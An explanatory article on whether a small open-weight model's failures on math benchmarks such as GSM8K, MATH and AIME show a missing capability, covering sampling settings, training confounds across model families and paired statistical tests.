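# What It Shows When a Small Open-Weight Math Model Fails and a Larger One Succeeds

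## Open-weight math models and the tests they are given

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has about seven billion. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download, run and retrain. Developers usually release these models in families of several sizes under one name, and researchers often give every size the same mathematics problems. The small model typically fails many problems that the larger one solves, and evaluators commonly interpret those failures as a lack of ability. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how a model arrives at an answer and how the test marks it.

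Research on model size relies on open-weight families because companies that sell access to closed models do not disclose parameter counts. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of novelty in model outputs, notes this in its list of models. Open weights also let outsiders choose the settings and rerun the test. A few developers publish much more than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, comes with the pre-training data, the code and 380 intermediate versions. Most open-weight releases include nothing comparable, so outsiders rarely know exactly what data a model was trained on.

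### How a model answers a problem

Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, often to make it follow instructions or hold a conversation. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, came in a base version (Llama 2) and a fine-tuned version (Llama 2-Chat) at each size. A fair comparison of sizes uses the same version at each size. This has become harder because developers now mix instructions and dialogue into the later stages of training, so a "base" model of 2026 may already have been trained on a great deal of both.

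To produce an answer, the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. Higher temperatures give more varied answers, so the right setting depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used 0 when a model had one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred. Temperature can also differ between model sizes. *K2-Horizon*'s final evaluations ran the 0.9B model at 0.6 and the larger models at 1.0.

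Most of the text a model writes on a math problem consists of intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model does not have to produce the answer all at once. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6B model to give the final answer alone, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. But Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) found in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that their models did worse on harder problems when they wrote out steps first. Developers have since trained models directly to write out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before its reply.

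Evaluators limit how many tokens a model can generate for each problem. *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set the limit at 2,048 tokens, while *K2-Horizon* allowed 500,000 for competition problems. A model gets no credit if it reaches the limit before giving its answer.

A program then marks the response by finding the final answer and comparing it with the reference. On the MATH test, the model must put its answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box. The marking rules ignore spaces, make units optional, and treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. Because the program doesn't check the working, a model can get full marks for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged. It also gets no marks for sound reasoning if the program can't read its final answer.

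The usual score is pass@1, the model's accuracy when it gets one attempt at each problem. Many evaluators now run the model several times on each problem and average the results, which gives a less noisy estimate of the same quantity.

### The tests

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems that people wrote for Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, who set aside 1,319 of them for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, and the question is how many each person gets (six). The researchers judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain serious errors.

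MATH is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, and 5,000 of them are for testing. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH.

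Running 5,000 problems on many models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use MATH-500, a subset that OpenAI selected in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as a representative sample across the seven subjects and five levels.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a Mathematical Association of America (MAA) contest for students who have excelled in earlier rounds. They have three hours to answer 15 questions. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes the exam easy to mark automatically. The MAA sets two papers a year, for a total of 30 new problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of a model's score on the full set.

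### One comparison from start to finish

The Llama 2 family is one example of models that can be compared by size. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained every size on two trillion tokens from the same mix of public data. They tested the base models with prompts that began with solved examples to show the format, eight for GSM8K and four for MATH. Each model gave one answer per problem. Newer models of the same sizes score far higher.

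| Llama 2 base model | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| 13B | 28.7 | 3.9 |
| 34B (not released) | 42.2 | 6.2 |
| 70B | 56.8 | 13.5 |

On GSM8K, the 7B model solved about 193 of the 1,319 problems and the 70B model solved about 749. The larger model therefore solved at least about 556 problems that the smaller one failed. The average scores do not show which problems these were, or whether the smaller model failed because it made an arithmetic slip, misread the question or gave an answer that the scoring program could not find.

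The models also differed in more than size. The 34B and 70B models used a lower learning rate and a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. These differences are probably minor beside a tenfold difference in parameters, but they mean that even comparing different-sized models from a single developer is not a perfectly controlled experiment.

The paper's detailed math results are a better source than its summary table. The table's combined math column is meant to average the two tests, but the entries for 7B and 13B give only the GSM8K score. As a result, the 13B model (28.7) appears to beat the 34B (24.2), although it does not beat it on either test.

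### Why evaluators compare sizes

The most common reason to compare a small model with a larger one is to choose between them. The larger one needs more memory and costs more to run. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the largest Gemma 4 model, at 31B, takes 64 gigabytes at standard precision, and the smallest takes 4.6. Compression reduces these to about 19 and 0.8 gigabytes. *K2-Horizon* assigns its 0.9B model to phones, its 3.7B and 7B models to consumer hardware, and its largest to servers with several graphics processors. Someone building a homework helper for a phone wants to know how much less accurate the small model is, and the difference in scores may be all they need.

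Developers also use small models to forecast how larger ones will perform, since a full-scale training run is too expensive to repeat. K2-Horizon's developers chose their training data this way, dropping the mix that scored best in their 1.5B runs because they projected it would be the worst of three at 32B. Some forecasts based on model size have been badly wrong. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that 80% on GSM8K would take a model with 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, more than a million times the size of Llama 2 7B. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that 40% on MATH would take about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, and concluded that progress would need better algorithms. Li and colleagues exceeded both scores in 2024 with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. The earlier extrapolations had assumed that the training recipe would stay the same, but it had changed by then.

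Evaluators also need to know what a released model can do, or what others could make it do. A developer can correct a closed model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta held back the 34B version of Llama 2 because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful behavior. An evaluator who mistakes unreliable success for inability will underestimate what people can do with the downloaded weights. To avoid that mistake, the evaluator needs to know why the small model fails, not only how its score differs from the larger model's.

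### The sizes of 2026

The 7B, 13B and 70B sizes have gone out of use. Later families often offer a pair to compare, such as 8B and 32B in Alibaba's Qwen3 or 20B and 120B in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Many models now also have two sizes, a total parameter count and a smaller count that is active for any one token. In these mixture-of-experts models, most layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. K2-Horizon 36B-A4B has about 36 billion parameters, of which between four and five billion are active for any one token. Most of its layers hold 100 experts, of which the router picks eight, plus one that every token passes through. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Memory depends mainly on the total count and computation on the active count, so "the smaller model" can be ambiguous. One model in *AlienBench*'s list, DeepSeek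 V4.1 Flash, has 552 billion parameters in total, with 8 billion active when processing input and 16 billion when generating output.

The sizes in model names are approximate. K2-Horizon 7B has 9.0 billion parameters including the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers, and 6.9 billion without them. Gemma 4's smallest model has 5 billion parameters but is described as "effective 2.3B."

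The table below gives scores for the two families. The K2-Horizon scores come from the end of mid-training, before the last round of fine-tuning, while the Gemma 4 scores come from finished models in thinking mode, so it is safer to compare models within a family than across the two.

| Model | Active parameters | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.9B | 53.1 | 12.3 |
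| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8B | 92.3 | 88.2 |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 6.9B | 95.1 | 87.6 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32.2B | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 4.7B | 94.9 | 92.1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 23.6B | 95.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.3B | – | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4.5B | – | 42.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | – | 77.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 3.8B | – | 88.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | – | 89.2 |

K2-Horizon's 3.7B model scores 92% on GSM8K, where Llama 2 70B scored 57%. K2-Horizon's scores on this test differ by less than four points from 3.7B to 375B, a hundredfold range in size. They drop steeply at 0.9B, but that model trained on 5 trillion tokens and the 3.7B model on 22 trillion, so the drop can't be attributed to size alone. In Gemma 4, the drop comes at a larger size, between 12B and E4B. As a result, two models with roughly four billion parameters score very differently on the same competition,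 with K2-Horizon's at 88% and Gemma 4's at 42%. Training data is a likely part of the explanation. K2-Horizon's includes solutions that larger models wrote for a pool of about 250 million math problems, a form of distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger one's outputs. Gemma 3 27B, which is from the previous generation and had no thinking mode, scored 20.8% on AIME 2026, well below the 2.3B model in Gemma 4.

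Outside competition mathematics, small open-weight models still trail larger ones by a wide margin. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, *K2-Horizon* reports 2.9% for its finished 32B model and 20.9% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. On the general Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B scores 11, the highest of any open-weight model that activates fewer than four billion parameters. K2-Horizon 36B-A4B scores 14, and Inkling 2 Mini, another small model, scores 20. The largest open-weight models are much closer to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

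## From a wrong answer to a missing capability: the argument and its premises

On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B solved at least 556 problems that Llama 2 7B failed. It is natural to conclude that the 7B model lacks an ability that the 70B model has, and that it lacks this ability because it is smaller. That conclusion depends on seven premises:

1. The 70B model solved problems that the 7B model missed.
2. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
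3. The 7B model would also miss these problems on repeated attempts.
4. The fault lay in its reasoning, and not in how it delivered its answer.
5. The test measures mathematical reasoning.
6. Training did not favor one size over the other.
7. Modest further training would not close the gap.

The published scores show that the 70B model solved problems the 7B model missed, and a gap of 42 percentage points on 1,319 problems is far too large to be due to chance. The other five premises need separate evidence.

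The conclusion also makes two claims, that the small model lacks the ability to solve the problem and that size explains the difference in results. Either could be true without the other. A 7B model might be unable to solve a problem because its training data contained too little mathematics, not because of its size. Or a 70B model might succeed more often purely because it is larger, even though the 7B model still solves the same problem in one try out of three.

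Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, compared model sizes more carefully than most evaluators do. They ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, ten times on each problem in a set of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming tests. They kept only the problems on which the larger model's pass rate (the share of attempts that were correct) was at least 0.6 higher, which left 115 problems for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. If two models each had a 50% chance of solving a problem, a gap this large in a given direction would appear less than 1% of the time. But the set can still include a problem that the larger model solved ten times out of ten and the smaller one four times, which the smaller model can clearly solve. Repeated runs also don't show whether the two models had comparable training.

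### What one wrong mark can mean

In an invented problem, a school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of its 30 pupils. How many pencils are left? The school has 168 pencils and gives away 150, so the answer is 18. If a 7B model tries this problem once and its answer is marked wrong, an evaluator who wants to know why could run the model another 20 times with the same settings and read the responses.

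If 19 of the 20 responses are correct, the wrong mark on the test came from a rare slip, such as working out 14 × 12 as 158 and answering 8.

If only six are correct, the model's ability is unreliable. Sometimes it multiplies 5 by 30, and sometimes it subtracts a single 5 from 168 and answers 163. With a pass rate of 30%, it will fail a one-attempt test 70% of the time. No agreed pass rate separates bad luck from unreliability, so reporting the rate itself is more informative.

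The evaluator may instead find an output failure, where the marking program found no readable final answer. The model might calculate correctly that 18 pencils are left, then recheck its arithmetic until it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can't tell from the mark alone whether the reasoning in such a response is right.

The remaining possibility is that the model lacks the ability under the stated conditions. In this case, it gives a readable answer all 20 times, and the answer is always 163. The conditions include the prompt, the temperature, the token limit and access to tools such as a calculator. A prompt that asked for the total number of pencils given away might produce the right answer. Twenty failures also don't prove that the model lacks the ability, since a model with a 10% pass rate would fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

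At temperature 0, rerunning the problem won't separate these cases, because the model will give much the same response each time. The evaluator would need to raise the temperature or reword the problem.

Real test results mix these causes. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy and format errors separately for several versions of Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers gave one version, trained with supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), eight attempts at each of the 30 problems on AIME 2026. Of its 240 responses, 29 were correct and 100 were not in the required format. It solved nine problems at least once, and about a fifth of the responses marked wrong (43 of 211) were on these problems that it could sometimes solve.

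The researchers then trained this version further, with the model acting as its own teacher. The share of responses in the required format fell from 58% to 4%, and accuracy fell from 12.1% to 2.1%. An evaluator who saw only the last score could easily have blamed the model's size. But output failures do not explain the whole gap between this model and a larger one. A Qwen3-4B model in the same comparison scored 65.8%, while the fine-tuned 1.7B model, before the further training, would have reached only 54% even if all 100 of its badly formatted responses had been correct.

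### Differences in pre-training

Researchers often compare model sizes within a family because they expect everything except size to stay the same. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of math problems in several languages, compares sizes within a family on the grounds that this holds the architecture, tokenizer and mix of pre-training data fixed. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) defines a family more loosely, as a set of models from one provider that typically share some features and differ in others. The families described in developers' technical reports fit this looser definition better.

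Llama 2 comes fairly close to the ideal, since every size had the same training data and the larger models' different form of attention probably mattered little. When Touvron and colleagues trained 30B test models with each form, the model with the form they chose for the larger models scored 5.3% on GSM8K and the other scored 4.9%. This is weak evidence, because both models were trained on only 150 billion tokens and solved few of the problems, but it doesn't suggest that attention could explain much of the 42-point gap between 7B and 70B.

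Although both models trained on the same text, Meta used about 1.7 million GPU-hours for the 70B model and 184,000 for the 7B model. The 7B model trained on roughly 286 tokens per parameter and the 70B model on 29, and neither had stopped improving when training ended. The scores therefore show what each size gained from the same text, but not how good a 7B model could become if a developer trained it with as much computation as a 70B model.

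Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 family is further from the ideal because, according to *Gemma 2* (2024), its sizes differed in both the amount of data and the training method.

| Gemma 2 base model | Training tokens | Method | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 trillion | Distillation | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| 9B | 8 trillion | Distillation | 68.6 | 36.6 |
| 27B | 13 trillion | Next-token prediction | 74.0 | 42.3 |

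In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from the one token that actually came next in the text. In Gemma 2's distillation, a larger "teacher" model supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the smaller "student" model learns to match those probabilities. Training minimizes

−Σ *P*<sub>T</sub>(*x* | context) log *P*<sub>S</sub>(*x* | context),

where *P*<sub>T</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token *x*, and the sum runs over all tokens. The student gets more information from each position in the text. It learns, for instance, that "9" and "nine" would both have been reasonable continuations, even though only one of them appeared.

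The Gemma team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without a 7B teacher. Its average score on three benchmarks was 67.7 with the teacher and 60.3 without. The change in training method therefore raised the score by about seven points at the same model size, although this figure is not specific to mathematics.

These differences have opposite effects on the Gemma 2 gap, since training the larger models on more data widens it and training the smaller ones with a teacher narrows it. From 2B to 9B, the GSM8K score rises by 44 points, but the training data also quadruples. From 9B to 27B, it rises by only five points, but the 27B model had no teacher. The scores therefore cannot establish that grade-school math ability appears somewhere between 2B and 9B or that further size adds little, although a plot of score against size might suggest both.

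The 27B model was trained without a teacher, but distillation might have improved it too. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation during pre-training can help even when the teacher is weaker than the student. In one experiment with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8B teacher produced a better student than an 8B teacher did. The 27B model's small lead over the 9B model may therefore understate the benefit of size.

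### Differences in post-training

Post-training turns a base model into a finished one, and developers often use a version that takes less compute for their smaller models. For Llama 2-Chat, Meta had the 70B model write several answers to each prompt, used a separate scoring model to pick the best, and fine-tuned the smaller models on those picks. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that this distilled some of the larger model's capabilities into the smaller ones, but did not measure how much. This help from the 70B model affects comparisons of the chat models but not of the base models.

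The Qwen3 models differ greatly in post-training as well as in size. Alibaba's Qwen team pre-trained every size on the same 36 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team then put its 32B and 235B-A22B models through four stages of post-training. These included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct ones. The smaller models skipped most of these stages. Instead, the team first trained them on responses from larger models. The smaller models then generated their own responses, and training moved their token probabilities toward those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

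The Qwen team tested reinforcement learning and distillation on the same partly trained 8B model. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 42.8% to 55.5% with reinforcement learning and to 65.5% with distillation, which took 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. The finished 8B model scores 67.3%, which is 5.6 points below the 32B model. If the team had stopped at the reinforcement learning version, the gap would have been about 17 points. The comparison is rough because the experiment covered only math and code, but it suggests that the choice of post-training method can change the gap between two model sizes about threefold.

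The finished models can also answer with or without a long reasoning trace. The scores below are averages over 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem.

| Qwen3 model | Main post-training method | With thinking (%) | Without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Distillation | 15.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.7B | Distillation | 36.8 | 9.8 |
| 4B | Distillation | 65.6 | 19.1 |
| 8B | Distillation | 67.3 | 20.9 |
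| 14B | Distillation | 70.4 | 23.3 |
| 32B | Four stages | 72.9 | 20.2 |
| 235B-A22B | Four stages | 81.5 | 24.7 |

Without thinking, the 8B model does slightly better than the 32B model. The five distilled models allow a fairer comparison of sizes because they had the same pre-training data and type of post-training. With thinking, their scores rise by 50 points from 0.6B to 4B and by only five from 4B to 14B. This is reasonably good evidence that size limits the very small models on this exam, but much weaker evidence that an 8B model lacks an ability that a 32B model has.

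The same problem affects Lin and Huang's results for Qwen3. They found a large, repeatable difference between the released 8B and 32B models on their 115 problems. But the 8B model learned mainly from larger models, while the 32B model went through its own reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from size, training or both.

Using one recipe for every size does not fully solve the problem either, because the same training can help some sizes more than others. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. Tuning raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by 25.1 points and the 70B model's by 8.6, narrowing the gap between them by 16.5 points. This may be partly because the 70B model started with a higher score and had less room to improve.

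### When the smaller model comes later

Developers sometimes release different sizes of a model family months apart and improve their methods in between. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts family from Thinking Machines Lab, is a recent example. The larger model has 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for any one token. Inkling-Small has 276 billion, with 12 billion active, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* describes its architecture as the same as the larger model's.

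The smaller model nevertheless scores higher on several reasoning tests. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), it gets 31.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, against 29.7% for Inkling. The company began training Inkling-Small later than Inkling, with a different mix of data and a revised recipe. It then distilled Inkling into the smaller model and added two weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling's post-training began instead with synthetic data from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Sebastian Raschka.

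The obvious explanation for this result is that better training outweighed a 3.5-fold difference in size, not that having fewer parameters improves reasoning. An evaluator who accepts training as the explanation when the smaller model wins should also consider it when the smaller model loses. Inkling still leads in knowledge and factual accuracy, so the changes in training did not make up for size in every area.

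Better pre-training data can have a similar effect before any post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model scored 74.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which activates many more parameters, scored 73.5%. The developers attribute the result partly to better selection of training data.

Differences in training matter even more when evaluators compare models from many families. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) tested 19 open models on a task outside mathematics. Size alone was a poor guide to which models would succeed, explaining about 9% of the variation, while size and type of training together explained 89%. The 89% figure probably overstates the effect of training, because the researchers limited base models to a single token but let other models write out their reasoning.

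### Better ways to isolate size

The most direct solution is to train a set of models for the purpose. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, in batches of about two million. The researchers accepted some settings that others thought would harm small models, because they cared more about consistency than about the best score at each size. Their models still performed about as well as others of the same size.

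About 45% of the way through training, the Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms had appeared more often in the training text, while the smaller models mostly did not. Every model had trained on the same text in the same order by that point, so the amount or order of the data cannot explain the difference.

Pythia does not isolate size perfectly. The learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest, and the larger models use more computation. The models were also trained on about a seventh as much text as Llama 2 and had no post-training. They are useful for studying how size affects learning, but results from them can't explain the gap between two finished reasoning models of 2026.

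For those models, evaluators can compare base versions pre-trained on the same data, or finished versions with the same post-training, as with the five distilled Qwen3 models. Developers can also vary the training while keeping the size fixed, as the Gemma and Qwen teams did. If a change in training moves the small model's score by as much as the gap between the small and large models' scores, that gap is poor evidence about the effect of size.

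Even a well-matched family usually has only one model of each size, and retraining that model from a different random starting point might change its score. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) added six larger models to a panel of smaller ones, including a 70B Llama model to compare with an 8B one. The paper did not estimate a trend across sizes because it had only one model at each size.

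## Telling a real difference from chance

The 42-point gap between Llama 2 7B and 70B on GSM8K is about 25 times its standard error, but gaps between newer models are often much smaller. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are only 5.6 points apart on AIME 2025, and they might have scored the same on another set of 30 problems.

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that unlimited testing would give. The two values are within 1.96 standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. When comparing two models, an evaluator can usually get a smaller standard error for the difference between their scores by using the results for every problem instead of only the two averages.

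### A paired comparison

In an invented example, a small and a large model each get one attempt at the same 500 problems.

| | Small model right | Small model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large model right | 280 | 60 |
| Large model wrong | 30 | 130 |

The large model solves 340 problems (68%) and the small one 310 (62%), so the gap is 6 points.

Someone who knows only the averages has to treat the two scores as separate samples. A score of *p* on *n* problems has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 2.1 points for the large model and 2.2 for the small one. The standard error of the gap is √(2.1² + 2.2²), or about 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.1 to 11.9 points, which barely excludes zero.

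A paired comparison uses the difference on each problem, which is +1 for the 60 problems that only the large model solved, −1 for the 30 that only the small one solved, and 0 for the other 410. The variance of these differences is 90/500 − 0.06² = 0.1764. The standard error is √(0.1764/500), or about 1.9 points, and the interval narrows to 2.3–9.7 points.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to find the same problems hard. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the general formula:

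Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

where *A* and *B* are the two models' marks on a problem. The more the models' successes coincide, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise in the gap. If their successes were unrelated, models scoring 68% and 62% would disagree on about 228 of the 500 problems. Here they disagree on only 90, and a lead of 30 is much more convincing among 90 disagreements than among 228. Without pairing, the evaluator would need almost 1,300 problems to measure the gap as precisely.

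McNemar's test applies the same idea directly. It ignores the 410 problems on which the models agree and asks whether the other 90 could have split 60 to 30 by chance. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the number going the large model's way would average 45 with a standard deviation of 4.7. The observed 60 is more than three standard deviations above that. The test statistic is

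χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10,

and a value this high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

Researchers use several versions of the test. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, a correction for small samples that would lower the statistic here to 9.3. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, computes the coin-toss probability exactly instead of approximating it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version because it tests only whether an optimized model has become less accurate than the original. A two-sided test is safer for comparing models of different sizes, unless the evaluator decided beforehand to look for a difference in only one direction.

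### Two explanations for the same results

The test shows that the large model is better on average. It doesn't show that the small model is unable to solve the 60 problems it missed, because two very different pairs of models could produce the same table.

Both models might be completely consistent. The large model would then solve those 60 problems every time, and the small one never would.

Alternatively, both models might be unreliable on some of the problems. Suppose both always solve the same 220 problems and never solve another 100. On the remaining 180, the small model succeeds half the time and the large one two-thirds of the time. One attempt each at those 180 would give, on average, 60 problems that both solve, 60 that only the large model solves, 30 that only the small one solves and 30 that neither solves. Adding the 220 to the first count and the 100 to the last gives exactly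 the table above, even though the small model can solve every problem that the large one can.

A second run would tell these cases apart. The small model would solve none of the 60 problems it missed if its results were consistent, and about 30 if they were unreliable.

The two cases also differ in where the uncertainty comes from. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same problem differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the test could have contained other, equally good problems. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the whole:

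Var(*A* − *B*) = Var<sub>*x*</sub>(E[*A* − *B*]) + E<sub>*x*</sub>(Var[*A* − *B*]).

The subscript *x* means "across problems", and the terms in square brackets refer to repeated attempts at one problem. The data variance is therefore the variance across problems of the difference between the two pass rates. The prediction variance is the average across problems of *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two pass rates on a problem.

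If each model attempts each of *N* problems *K* times, the squared standard error of the gap is (data variance + prediction variance/*K*)/*N*. More attempts per problem reduce the prediction noise but not the data noise.

| | Consistent models | Unreliable models |
|---|---|---|
| Data variance | 0.1764 | 0.0064 |
| Prediction variance | 0 | 0.1700 |
| Standard error, one attempt (points) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
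| Standard error, ten attempts (points) | 1.9 | 0.7 |

### How noisy real models are

Wang measured both kinds of noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of marks on individual questions. For MATH-500, the data included about 1,000 answers from each model to each problem. The table uses his simplest example, HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. It shows how far apart the scores of two typical models near 50% must be for the difference to reach the usual 5% significance level. "Averaged" means that each model makes enough attempts to remove most of the prediction noise.

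| Comparison | Standard error (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging each help a little, but together they reduce the smallest detectable difference to about a third. This works because prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in a paired comparison. On MATH-500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Real models therefore resemble the unreliable pair in the example more than the consistent one.

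That finding comes from pairs of models with similar scores, so it is weak evidence about a gap as wide as Llama 2's. It also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, although the total was about the same.

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who can see only the published average scores. With one attempt per problem, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the invented example, this gives 2.1 points, close to the 1.9 from the full calculation. For two models that score around 70% on a 30-problem AIME, it gives 8.4 points.

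In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small math models (1.5B and 7B parameters) on three math tests, using 20 random seeds for each. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, so a new seed gives a new set of answers. The researchers reported that scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The variation reached 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, an easier competition set with 40 problems.

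The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but a score from independent attempts at 30 problems can't have a true standard deviation above about 9 points. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's later re-evaluation, the nine models had standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.2 to 1.4 on MATH-500.

That re-evaluation compares the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs, with ten runs for the three competitions and three for MATH-500.

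| Test | Problems | 1.5B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 52.3 ± 6.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 39.0 ± 5.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 91.5 ± 2.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |

The 7B model is clearly better. Even on AIME 2025, if each model were run once, the 1.5B model would score higher only about 2% of the time. But if the true gap were 5 points and the noise stayed the same, the 1.5B model would score higher about a quarter of the time.

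Chance can also make a model seem improved when it isn't. Open-RS is a set of three models made by training the same 1.5B model further. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several competition tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues reran the models, they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers recommend using at least ten seeds for tests this small.

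### Temperature, hardware and other settings

Scores also depend on how an evaluator runs the models. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, a model's average score changed by as much as 15 points. Changing top-*p*, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, changed scores by up to 8 points. On AIME 2024, a 1.5B model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters, and a 7B model's score varied by up to 6.

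Some of this variation is probably chance that averaging did not remove. If each score averaged ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, five identical clusters would still differ by about 4 points from highest to lowest, and eleven identical temperature settings by about 6. The reported effects are larger, though the hardware effect only modestly so.

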